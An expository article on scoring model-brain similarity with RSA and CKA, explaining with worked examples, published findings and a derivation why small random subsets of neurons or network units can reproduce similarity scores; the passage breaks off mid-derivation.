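# Matching representational similarity scores with small random subsets of units, and what this means for comparing models with brains

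## How similarity between a model and a brain is scored

Neuroscientists use artificial neural networks as models of parts of the brain, especially the visual system. To test a model, they present the same stimuli to the network and to an animal or a person, record both sets of responses, and summarize their similarity as a single score. Two of the most widely used methods are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both compare which stimuli evoke nearly the same response in each system and which evoke very different responses.

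A *unit* is one recorded neuron, one voxel (the small volume of tissue that a brain scanner measures) or one activation in a layer of a network. A *population* is all the units available in one recording or one layer. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, found that 5% of a population's units can give almost the same score as all of them. What the score measures depends on what information about the responses the formulas keep.

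### From responses to a score

Both scores start from a response matrix $X$ with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Each entry is a single number, such as a neuron's firing rate averaged over repeated presentations of the stimulus. A row is the population's response pattern to one stimulus, and a column is one unit's tuning, meaning its responses across the stimuli.

RSA turns the matrix into a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), the table of distances between the response patterns to every pair of stimuli. With Euclidean distance, and $x_i$ for the pattern evoked by stimulus $i$, the entries are

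$$D_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert .$$

The table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so $n$ stimuli give $n(n-1)/2$ distinct distances. A second system with response matrix $Y$ has its own RDM for the same stimuli. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. This is usually Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends comparing the ranks of model distances and brain distances because a linear relation between the two is a strong assumption, particularly for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity only indirectly. In the paper's simulated data, two crude category models, which predict many tied distances, scored higher on Spearman's rank correlation than the model that had generated the data.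 The generating model scored highest on Kendall's $\tau_A$, a rank correlation that counts the pairs of distances that are in the same order in both tables.

CKA starts from inner products instead of distances. Subtract each unit's mean over the stimuli from its column, so that $X$ and $Y$ are centered, and form the kernel matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each entry of $K$ is the inner product of the population's responses to two stimuli, large and positive when the patterns point the same way. Linear CKA, in the form that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

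$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} .$$

Here $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The right-hand form gives the same score in terms of units, since its numerator sums the squared inner product of every unit in one system with every unit in the other. Anyone who reports a CKA score should include the formula, because Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) counted at least 12 variants in use under that name.

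### Four stimuli and three units

Take a population of three units and four pictures, with these firing rates:

| Stimulus | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| cat | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| car | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| truck | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A separates animals from vehicles. Unit B does so by degrees. Unit C responds to the dog and the car more than to the cat and the truck. The distance between dog and car is $\sqrt{(6-2)^2 + (5-2)^2 + (3-3)^2} = 5$, and the other five follow in the same way. Now drop unit C and recompute everything, or keep unit C and drop the other two:

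| | All three units | A and B | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| car–truck | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| cat–car | 4.90 | 4.47 | 2.00 |
| dog–car | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| cat–truck | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| dog–truck | 6.00 | 5.66 | 2.00 |
| RSA score against all three | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.43 |
| CKA against all three | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

For CKA, subtract the unit means (4, 3 and 2). The dog's pattern becomes (2, 2, 1) and the cat's (2, 1, −1), so their kernel entry is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. The full tables, with all three units on the left and with A and B on the right, are

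$$K=\begin{pmatrix}9&5&-5&-9\\5&6&-6&-5\\-5&-6&6&5\\-9&-5&5&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{AB}=\begin{pmatrix}8&6&-6&-8\\6&5&-5&-6\\-6&-5&5&6\\-8&-6&6&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Matching entries multiply and sum to 648, the squared lengths of the two tables are 668 and 644, and $648/\sqrt{668 \times 644} = 0.988$.

The RSA score is a perfect 1 even though a third of the units are gone. But the distance between dog and cat fell by more than half, because unit C carried most of the distinction between them. This doesn't affect Spearman's correlation, since dog–cat was already tied for the smallest distance in the table and still is. It affects CKA only slightly, because the large contrast between animals and vehicles dominates both kernel matrices, and squaring and summing gives large entries most of the weight.

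### How closely RSA and CKA are related

RSA, which developed in neuroscience, and CKA, which developed in machine learning, are nearly the same method, though many people treat them as separate kinds of evidence. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that the two largely coincide once RSA includes a centering step. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) states the exact conditions. RSA gives exactly the same score as linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, centers the RDMs so that every row and column sums to zero, and compares them by cosine instead of by rank.

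A squared distance is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. Centering removes the first two terms, because each is constant along a row or a column, and leaves −2 times the centered kernel matrix. Both matrices being compared have this factor of −2, so it cancels in the cosine.

Without centering, the two scores can differ. Suppose one system places three stimuli at equal steps along a line with the third in the middle, while the other puts the first two on the same spot and the third elsewhere. Their CKA is 0, but the cosine between their uncentered tables of squared distances is 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower value, so the minimum for an uncentered score of this kind is well above zero. The proof does not extend to rank-based RSA, the most common kind, which is why the worked example could give 1.00 for one score and 0.99 for the other. Even so,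 agreement between RSA and CKA on the same data is weak corroboration, because they share so much of the calculation.

### Why no unit needs a partner

The basic obstacle in comparing two networks is that they receive the same inputs, but no neuron in one corresponds to any particular neuron in the other (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*). RSA and CKA avoid this obstacle by reducing each population to a stimulus-by-stimulus table. A recording of 600 neurons and a layer of 2,000 activations yield tables of the same size, with rows and columns in the same order. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Researchers using it don't need to estimate a mapping between units and voxels, which would usually require a separate data set.

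The price is that the tables contain nothing about which unit did what. Multiply the response matrix by any rotation $R$ of the unit axes, so that every new unit is a mixture of the old ones. Because $RR^\top = I$,

$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top .$$

The kernel matrix is unchanged. Euclidean and cosine distances both follow from inner products, so RDMs built from them stay the same too, and so does every score computed from these tables. Reordering the units is a special case. (Correlation distance, another popular choice, lacks this property in general, because it first subtracts each pattern's mean over the units, and that mean depends on the axes.)

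Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, imagine someone secretly rotating a data set from primary visual cortex. The electrophysiologist no longer recognizes the tuning curves, because every channel now responds a little to stimuli everywhere in the visual field, but RSA still gives the same results. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen also note that the same distance can come from large response differences in a few neurons or small differences in many.

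The choice of axes does matter when units are dropped, because dropping units is not a rotation. In the example, replacing units A and C with $(A+C)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(A-C)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves all six distances unchanged, so any whole-population score is the same for both versions. But dropping A from the original population leaves a CKA of 0.93 with the whole, and dropping C leaves 0.99, while dropping one of the two mixed units leaves 0.94 or 0.97, depending on which is dropped. How well a subset matches the whole population therefore depends on how the population's geometry is spread across its units, which the whole-population score does not measure.

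### Two other measures

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one cloud of stimulus points can be rotated onto another. Bertram and colleagues compute it on the first 15 principal components (the directions along which responses vary most). After centering each cloud and scaling it to unit size, they take 1 minus the smallest sum of squared differences that rotation can achieve.

Regression-based predictivity works differently, since it fits a mapping. The researcher learns weights that predict each recorded neuron or voxel from the model's units, and scores the share of variance explained,

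$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert Y - XB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2},$$

with $X$ for the model and $Y$ for the brain, or else the correlation between predicted and measured responses. The score is asymmetric: predicting the model from the brain gives another number. It also has to come from stimuli that played no part in the fit, because a model with at least as many linearly independent units as there are stimuli can fit any responses perfectly.

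Some work combines these families. BBScore, a benchmarking framework described in Stanford course slides, offers 21 metrics, including ridge regression and RSA. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports RSA and CKA in both classical and "voxel-encoding" forms. The voxel-encoding form first fits a linear readout from model features to brain responses, then compares the tables. A published "RSA score" may therefore include a fitted mapping, in which case it reflects geometry that the model's features have only after reweighting.

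### Part-whole scores and model-brain scores

Any of these measures can compare any two response matrices, and research on small subsets uses them for two different comparisons. A *part-whole score* is the similarity between a subset of units and the full population that contains it. A *model-brain score* is the similarity between a model's units and recorded brain responses to the same stimuli. The worked example produced part-whole scores, as did the subset experiments of Bertram and colleagues, who compared subpopulations with their own full populations in mouse retina, mouse visual cortex and artificial networks. Most evidence about subsets comes from part-whole scores, while most claims about brains rest on model-brain scores.

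A subset's part-whole score does not determine its model-brain score, but for CKA it limits how far that score can be from the whole layer's. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between subset and brain can differ from the angle between whole layer and brain by at most the angle between subset and layer. Suppose a subset has a part-whole CKA of 0.95, which is an angle of about 18 degrees, and the whole layer has a model-brain CKA of 0.50, which is 60 degrees. The subset's model-brain CKA could then be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.75. Even a part-whole CKA of 0.99 leaves a range from 0.37 to 0.62. Real subsets may score much closer to the whole layer than these limits require, but this has to be measured.

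Noise also affects the two comparisons differently. A subset's recorded responses are taken from the recording of the whole, so the same measurement errors enter both tables, and the part-whole score can approach 1 no matter how poor the recording is. A model's responses don't contain those errors, so noise lowers the model's score.

### The noise ceiling

A model-brain score means little without a *noise ceiling*, which is the score that the true model (the one that generated the brain's responses) would be expected to reach given the noise in the data. The ceiling is below 1 partly because measurements are noisy. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) adds that people differ from one another, so no single RDM can match all of them.

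Nobody has the true model, so Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. For the upper bound, they average the RDMs of all subjects (after converting them to ranks, if the score is Spearman's) and correlate that average with each subject's own RDM. The result is too high because the average includes that subject. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's RDM with the average of the others, which gives a result that is too low because the average is based on limited data.

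*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, which compares audio networks with human fMRI data, uses the lower bound as its ceiling. It split 165 sounds into training and test sets ten times and built each participant's RDM from the 82 test sounds. For each split, it computed the Spearman correlation between each participant's RDM and the average RDM of the others, then took each participant's median over the ten splits. The ceiling was the mean of these medians over participants.

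A score of 0.30 is poor under a ceiling of 0.80 but nearly as good as the data allow under a ceiling of 0.35. In the second case, Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment before looking for a better model. When a model reaches the ceiling, Schütt and colleagues say only that the data cannot statistically reject it, and that more data might reveal its remaining faults. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should count as brain-like only when both its behavior and its internal activity match the brain up to the ceiling.

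Papers differ in whether they correct scores for the ceiling. The audio study drew the ceiling on its graphs and left the scores uncorrected, and *Multimodal Scaling Laws* likewise reports RSA and CKA values without noise normalization. Other researchers divide scores by the ceiling, which can turn a raw 0.30 into a reported 0.86. Model-brain scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers treated the ceiling the same way and used the same formula and stimuli.

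## Measuring how few units reproduce the score

A subset sweep measures how the part-whole score rises as a subset grows from one unit to the full population. It requires only the response matrix the researcher already has. In sweeps of mouse recordings and vision networks, a few dozen to a few hundred units can be enough to reproduce the score. How well this number generalizes to other data depends on the stimuli, the score and the rule for choosing units.

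### How to run a sweep

With random subsets, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the stimuli and use the same ones for every subset. Write down the number of stimuli $n$ as well as the number of units $N$.
2. Choose the subset sizes. Most of the rise usually happens among very small subsets, so the sizes should lie close together there and can spread out later, for example 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on up to $N$.
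3. Draw many random subsets of each size, without replacement. A hundred per size is affordable, because each one needs only a new RDM or kernel matrix.
4. Compute the part-whole score of every subset, with one formula throughout.
5. Plot the mean score and its spread over the draws. Mark the horizontal axis in numbers of units, and add the fraction of the population as a second scale.
6. Read off the smallest size whose mean score reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

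Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, turned the last step into a single number, which they call diffused redundancy:

$$\mathrm{DR}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\,\min\bigl\{k : \bar S_k \ge \delta\, S_N\bigr\} .$$

Here $\bar S_k$ is the mean score of subsets of $k$ units, $S_N$ is the score of the full layer (1 for CKA), and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A value of 0.9 at $\delta = 0.9$ means that a researcher can discard 90% of the units at random and still keep, on average, 90% of the full score. The mean is defined over every possible subset of size $k$, but there are far too many to compute, so Nanda and colleagues tried a few sizes and drew five subsets at each.

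The stimuli are a sample, just as the units are, so similarity estimates also depend on which stimuli are used. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) studies how these estimates vary when both the inputs and the neurons are subsampled, using random networks and macaque recordings. Repeating a sweep on random halves of the stimuli takes little compute and gives a simple check on how much the results depend on the stimuli.

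Regression is a stricter test of whether a small subset of units captures the whole layer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) fits a linear map to predict all the activations of a wide layer from a small chunk of them, and reports the share of variance explained. It then measures how strongly the prediction errors correlate across units. Correlated errors would mean that the chunk misses something many other units share, rather than only details peculiar to single units, a distinction CKA alone can't make.

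### Mouse retina and visual cortex

Bertram and colleagues ran their sweep on two collections of mouse recordings. One has 1,139 neurons from the retina and 630 from primary visual cortex (V1). Its stimuli are six classes of drifting gratings and flowing patterns, each moving in eight directions, for 48 conditions. The other comes from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public survey of mouse visual cortex. It covers five visual areas and two sets of stimuli: gratings in 40 conditions (eight directions at five temporal frequencies) and a 30-second natural movie cut into 156 scenes.

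They drew random subsets at 14 preset fractions of the population and at absolute counts from 1 to 20 neurons, repeating the draws with 10 seeds. They scored every subset against its full population on eight metrics. Four use responses averaged over time: RSA, CKA, Procrustes similarity, and the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a stimulus's class from the five most similar responses. The other four use the responses' time course: RSA computed in each time bin, Procrustes similarity between response paths, the correlation between the speeds at which the two populations' responses change, and dynamical similarity analysis, which fits a linear dynamical system to each population and compares the two systems.

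All eight metrics leveled off near their ceiling by 5% of the neurons, but only with the best selection strategies, such as taking the neurons that contribute most to the main direction of variation. For random subsets, Bertram and colleagues write that RSA and CKA stay near ceiling "at moderate fractions" but give no number, so the 5% figure can't be applied to random subsets.

Five percent is about 57 retinal neurons or 31 V1 neurons, and 1% is about 11 or 6. With only 48 stimuli, the centered response patterns span at most 47 dimensions, however many neurons contribute to them. Fifty-seven neurons with suitable tuning could therefore reproduce the geometry of all 1,139 exactly. A sweep with several thousand varied images would be a much harder test.

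"Near ceiling" also covers a fair range of scores. Bertram and colleagues list values for subsets of about 100 neurons, which they chose to cover the population's variety of responses (50 well-separated neurons and the nearest neighbor of each):

| Population | Stimuli | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 48 grating and flow conditions | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| V1 | 48 grating and flow conditions | 0.91 | 0.92 |
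| Five Allen areas | 40 grating conditions | 0.73–0.88 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Five Allen areas | 156 movie scenes | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |

Subsets of 100 neurons, which are 9% of the retinal population and 16% of the V1 population, reach an RSA score of only about 0.9. In the Allen recordings, subsets of the same size from the same areas score almost perfectly on the movie but clearly lower on the gratings. The number of neurons needed to reproduce the score therefore depends on both the population and the stimulus set.

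### Vision networks

Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues used random subsets throughout. Their main test case was ResNet50, an image classifier whose penultimate layer has 2,048 units. They compared two versions trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to make the network fail.

In the adversarially trained network, a random 10% of the units (205) reached a part-whole CKA above 0.9, averaged over five draws. The ordinary network needed a larger fraction to reach any given score. Scores varied little between draws in both networks, and the curves looked much the same with all four image collections.

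Nanda and colleagues also compared random subsets with each other. Two random 10% subsets of the adversarially trained layer had a CKA of about 0.8, averaged over ten pairs, and the ordinary network needed 20% subsets to reach that. Two independent 10% subsets of 205 units each share only about 20 units, so their similarity is better evidence of redundancy than the part-whole score. The two results are consistent, because under sampling theory the score between two subsets should be roughly the square of the part-whole score, and 0.9 squared is 0.81.

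Nanda and colleagues tested how well a classifier performs with only some of a layer's units. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. They trained one probe on the whole layer and others on random subsets of its units, then measured each probe's accuracy on new images. The table converts their published fractions for networks with ordinary training into the number of random units that gave at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy. These numbers are coarse because they tried only a few subset sizes.

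| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 115 (30%) | 192 (50%) | 192 (50%) | 77 (20%) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 (20%) | 256 (50%) | 256 (50%) | 51 (10%) |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 (10%) | 1,024 (50%) | 1,638 (80%) | 205 (10%) |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 (5%) | 410 (20%) | 1,024 (50%) | 102 (5%) |
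| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 (5%) | 819 (20%) | 819 (20%) | 205 (5%) |

The number of units needed depends heavily on the task. In ResNet50, a tenth of the layer is enough to sort pets by breed, but sorting flowers takes four fifths. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more units. The CKA curves hardly differed across the four image collections, so a subset can have the same CKA with the full layer on two sets of images but lose little accuracy on one and a lot on the other. Nanda and colleagues conclude that high similarity is necessary for similar accuracy but does not guarantee it.

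A probe using the full layer was about equally accurate on every class, but as units were dropped, its errors became concentrated in a few classes. Nanda and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, an inequality measure from economics that is 0 when accuracy is the same for every class. The index rose in every model and on every data set as accuracy fell. A probe using a tenth of a layer may therefore have good average accuracy but fail almost entirely on a handful of classes.

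Two comparisons help explain why random units do so well. With more than about 20% of the layer, a probe on $k$ random units was nearly as accurate as a probe on the top $k$ principal components, which capture the most variance that $k$ dimensions can. With fewer units, it was less accurate. A probe on $k$ random mixtures of the whole layer was also clearly less accurate than one on $k$ of the original units. For classification, then, the network's own axes are better than arbitrary ones, even though RSA and CKA scores for whole populations don't depend on the choice of axes.

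The redundancy disappears in narrow layers. Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with fewer units in the penultimate layer and found that the narrower the layer, the larger the fraction of units a probe needed. With eight units, it needed more than 90%, which means all eight. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had almost no effect on redundancy at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8, and the same was true of a penalty on correlated units. Even a network trained to pack the most useful information into its first few units did reasonably well when the probe used randomly chosen units. Nanda and colleagues conjecture that wide layers naturally produce this kind of redundancy.

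If that is right, the fraction of units needed reflects the layer's width, which an engineer chose, as much as what the network learned. The CIFAR-10 column of the table is consistent with this. Its fractions differ by a factor of six, from 5% to 30%, but its counts differ only by a factor of two, from 102 to 205. The Flowers column fits less well, with counts from 192 to 1,638.

### Language models

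The closest replications in language models measured task performance rather than part-whole CKA. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers for use in search and classification. Deleting a random half of the numbers lowered performance by less than 10% on average across 26 tasks, and the results varied little across ten random draws.

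They attribute this to random cuts removing helpful and harmful dimensions together, rather than to redundancy in the usual sense. As they trained an encoder further, its dimensions became less correlated, yet the share of performance that survived halving barely changed. When they removed one dimension at a time, many removals improved the results, including 430 of the 1,024 in the encoder E5-large on classification tasks. However, each removal changed E5-large's average score by less than a thousandth, so the sign of any single effect may mean little.

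*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) favors redundancy as the explanation. It kept the first dimensions instead of random ones. Two large encoders lost very little classification performance with 8 dimensions, about 0.2% of the original number, but E5-large lost about 13 points when cut to 128 dimensions, an eighth of its length. As in vision, how many units are enough depends on the use. Cutting dimensions hurt classification least, then clustering, and did more harm to search and judgments of sentence similarity.

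The sharpest contrast came from text generation, where Takeshita and colleagues removed either the first or the last half of the final hidden layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the step that picks the next word. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama fell from 68% to about 58% and Qwen from 72% to 71%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, both fell from about 76% to below 5%. Both models kept more than 96% of their score on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, but this overstates how well they did. All four cuts gave exactly 50.07, the percentage of questions in that test that have no answer, so a model that declined every question would get the same score.

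CKA can stay high despite such a collapse. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed half of a model's layers rather than half of its units. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, accuracy fell to chance, but the remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original model. This result agrees with the probe experiments in that the large contrasts between stimuli, which dominate CKA, can remain when the finer distinctions that a task needs are gone.

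### How a sweep can mislead

The most basic problem is that the subset is part of the whole. The numerator of CKA pairs every unit in one population with every unit in the other, so each unit in the subset is also paired with itself, and these self-pairings are as large as possible. In the earlier example of four pictures, unit C had a CKA of 0.19 with A, B and C together, and four fifths of the numerator came from C paired with itself. With A and B alone, its CKA is 0.04.

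An extreme case shows how large the effect can get. Suppose that every unit varies independently of every other, with equal variance, and that there are very many stimuli. No unit then carries any information about another, and two subsets with no units in common have a CKA of 0. The part-whole CKA of $k$ units is nevertheless

$$\sqrt{k/N} ,$$

which is 0.71 for half the population and 0.5 for a quarter. At 5% it is 0.22, so containment alone cannot produce the plateaus in the mouse data. It matters most for larger subsets.

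Few stimuli raise CKA further, even between unrelated populations. When the units greatly outnumber the stimuli, random patterns all lie at about the same distance from one another, and any two tables of such patterns look alike to CKA. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, cite a formula for the score between two matrices of unrelated random numbers, with $n$ stimuli and with $k$ and $m$ units:

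$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/k)(1+n/m)}} .$$

For 48 stimuli, 57 units and the other 1,082 units in a population the size of the retinal one, this gives a floor of 0.72, which is far above 0. A CKA of 0.97 from 57 neurons would still be well above that floor. Bertram and colleagues argue that subset size does not confound their metrics because the metrics are normalized or based on correlation. Normalization removes the effect of overall response strength, but not the effect of subset size. Rank-based RSA does not have the same floor, because the distances in unrelated populations fall in unrelated orders, so the plateau in RSA is more informative than the one in CKA.

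Shuffling the order of the stimuli separately for each unit destroys any shared geometry, so rerunning the whole sweep on the shuffled data is an easy way to measure the floor, the score expected from unrelated data. A version of CKA already common in machine learning corrects for the number of stimuli, which brings that expected score to 0.

Testing too few random subsets at each size is another weakness. If one subset in ten scored badly, five draws would miss all the bad ones 59% of the time and ten draws would miss them 35% of the time, but a hundred draws would almost certainly catch some. Small error bars are also less reassuring for large subsets, because two random halves of a population share half their units on average and so can't differ much. The plot should show the lowest score at each size as well as the mean.

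Reporting the fraction of units can mislead when the population size is arbitrary, as it often is. For one vision transformer, Bertram and colleagues started with up to 151,296 candidate units in a layer and kept the 2,000 with the strongest activations as the "full" population. Five percent of those 2,000 is 100 units, which is less than 0.1% of the largest layer. The 1,139 recorded retinal neurons are also a sample of a retina, and their number depends on the experiment. A count of units can at least be compared with the number of stimuli and the count from another study.

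Using disjoint subsets avoids the problem of containment. Each repetition shuffles the units, assigns the first $k$ to one subset and the next $k$ to the other, and computes the score between them, so $k$ can be at most half the population. In brain data, fluctuations that affect many neurons at once can still raise the score if both subsets come from the same trials. Averaging odd-numbered trials for one subset and even-numbered trials for the other prevents this.

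Scores between disjoint subsets err in the opposite direction and come out too low. Chun and colleagues used recordings from two macaques, with 1,046 electrodes in one animal and 960 in the other, spread over V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, three stages of visual processing. They compared disjoint sets of electrodes within one area of one animal. Both sets sample the same area, so the true CKA is 1 on average. The usual estimates were well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, even with 2,000 images, because sampling error in each small set inflates the denominator of CKA without a matching increase in the numerator. An estimator that leaves out the pairings of a unit with itself stayed close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

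## Why small random subsets can be enough

Random subsets do well because a kernel matrix is an average over units, and the precision of a sample average depends on the size of the sample and hardly on the size of the population. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. This lets us derive the expected score for a random subset of any size.

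### From an average to an expected score

Let the columns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the centered responses of $N$ units to the same stimuli. Each unit has a kernel matrix of its own, $x_u x_u^\top$, which holds the products of its responses to every pair of stimuli. The population's kernel matrix is the sum of these tables. CKA ignores overall scale, so dividing by $N$ changes nothing and gives the average

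$$\bar K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} x_u x_u^\top .$$

Suppose we draw $k$ units at random and average their tables into $\hat K$. Every unit is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected value of each entry of $\hat K$ is the corresponding entry of $\bar K$. This makes $\hat K$ an unbiased estimate of $\bar K$ for any $k$, though a very noisy one when $k = 1$.

In the numerator of CKA, $\langle \hat K, \bar K\rangle$, the errors cancel on average and leave $\lVert \bar K\rVert^2$. In the denominator they don't cancel, because the length of a noisy table includes the noise:

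$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat K\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar K\rVert^2 + \frac{V - \lVert \bar K\rVert^2}{k} .$$

Here $V$ is the average squared length of one unit's table. The formula is the usual rule that the variance of a mean is the variance of a single draw divided by the number of draws.

Suppose that all units respond with equal strength, meaning that $\lVert x_u\rVert^2$ has the same value $s$ for every unit. Then each unit's table has squared length $s^2$, so $V = s^2$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\bar K$ sum to $s$, and their squares sum to $\lVert \bar K\rVert^2$. The ratio of $V$ to $\lVert \bar K\rVert^2$ is therefore

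$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} ,$$

which is the *effective dimension*, also known as the participation ratio. Putting $V = D\,\lVert \bar K\rVert^2$ into the denominator of CKA gives

$$\text{part-whole CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (D-1)/k}} .$$

The effective dimension $D$ is a soft count of the directions along which the population's responses vary. If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, $D$ is $m$. If the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, $D$ is only 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one direction. In the earlier example of four pictures and three units, the eigenvalues sum to 30 and their squares to 668, so $D$ is $900/668 = 1.35$. It is close to 1 because the responses vary almost entirely along the contrast between animals and vehicles. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations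 from Finite Samples*, cite evidence that the $D$ largest components typically hold 70–80% of the variance in a data set.

The formula gives these scores for random subsets of a large population:

| Effective dimension | 10 units | 50 units | 100 units | 500 units | Units needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 83 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 454 |
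| 100 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 916 |

A score of 0.95 takes about $9.3(D-1)$ units and a score of 0.99 takes about $49(D-1)$, so going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes more than four times as many units as reaching 0.95. A plot of score against subset size therefore looks flat long before the subset captures the whole geometry.

The formula does not include the population's size. If $D$ were 100, 5% of the 1,139 retinal neurons (57 neurons) would score about 0.60, while 5% of a population of 100,000 (5,000 neurons) would score 0.99. A finding that 5% of units are enough therefore does not carry over to a population of a different size, even one with identical geometry.

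### Small populations and strong units

The derivation approximates the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages. For units of equal strength, this is exact when $k = 1$, where the mean score is $1/\sqrt{D}$, and close when $k$ is large, because the length of $\hat K$ then varies little between draws. Two other simplifications matter more in practice.

The formula assumes that the subset is a small share of the population. When the share is larger, sampling without replacement reduces the sampling error, and the term $(D-1)/k$ must be multiplied by $(N-k)/(N-1)$. This factor is 0.95 for 57 of 1,139 neurons, so the correction is small, but it is about one half when the subset is half of a large population. If every unit varies independently and with equal strength, $D$ equals $N$, and the corrected formula reduces to $\sqrt{k/N}$, which is the score that results solely from the population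 containing the subset.

The other is equal strength. If a few units respond far more strongly than the rest, they supply most of the kernel matrix, and a small random subset will usually contain too few of them or too many. The formula still holds approximately if $D$ gives way to a larger number,

$$D_s = D\,(1 + c^2),$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the units' strengths divided by their mean. Call $D_s$ the sampling dimension. Suppose that $D$ is 10 and that one unit in twenty has 20 times the response variance of the others. Then $c^2$ is about 4.5, $D_s$ is 55, and a score of 0.95 takes about 500 units instead of 83. Scaling every unit to the same variance beforehand removes the problem, but it also changes the full kernel matrix, and with it the score that the subset is supposed to reproduce.

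Chun and colleagues arrived at a factor of the same form in their work on comparing sparsely sampled populations. They assume that each unit's variance has been normalized, and they take $D$ in the limit of infinitely many stimuli, whereas the derivation above holds the stimuli fixed. In their simulations of two populations with a true CKA of 1, the measured scores followed the predicted curve. With a dimension of 300 and 200 units from each population, the predicted score is 0.40.

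### Two subsets, or a subset and a brain

If two random subsets are independent, the errors in their tables are independent too, so the numerator of CKA is again right on average. Both lengths in the denominator now include noise, so the reduction applies twice, and the expected score is the square of the part-whole score. The scores that Nanda and colleagues reported for random tenths of the adversarially trained ResNet50 fit this relation: 0.9 between part and whole, and 0.8 between two subsets. Working backwards from either score gives a sampling dimension between 50 and 60. For the network with ordinary training, where two subsets had to be twice as large to reach 0.8, the sampling dimension is near 130. On this reading, adversarial training left the layer with fewer, or more evenly shared, directions of variation.

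The same argument covers model-brain scores. Let $L$ be the brain's kernel matrix. The expected value of $\langle \hat K, L\rangle$ is $\langle \bar K, L\rangle$, because $\hat K$ is unbiased, and the only change is again the extra length of $\hat K$. For random units,

$$\text{expected model-brain CKA} \approx \frac{\text{full model-brain CKA}}{\sqrt{1 + (D-1)/k}} ,$$

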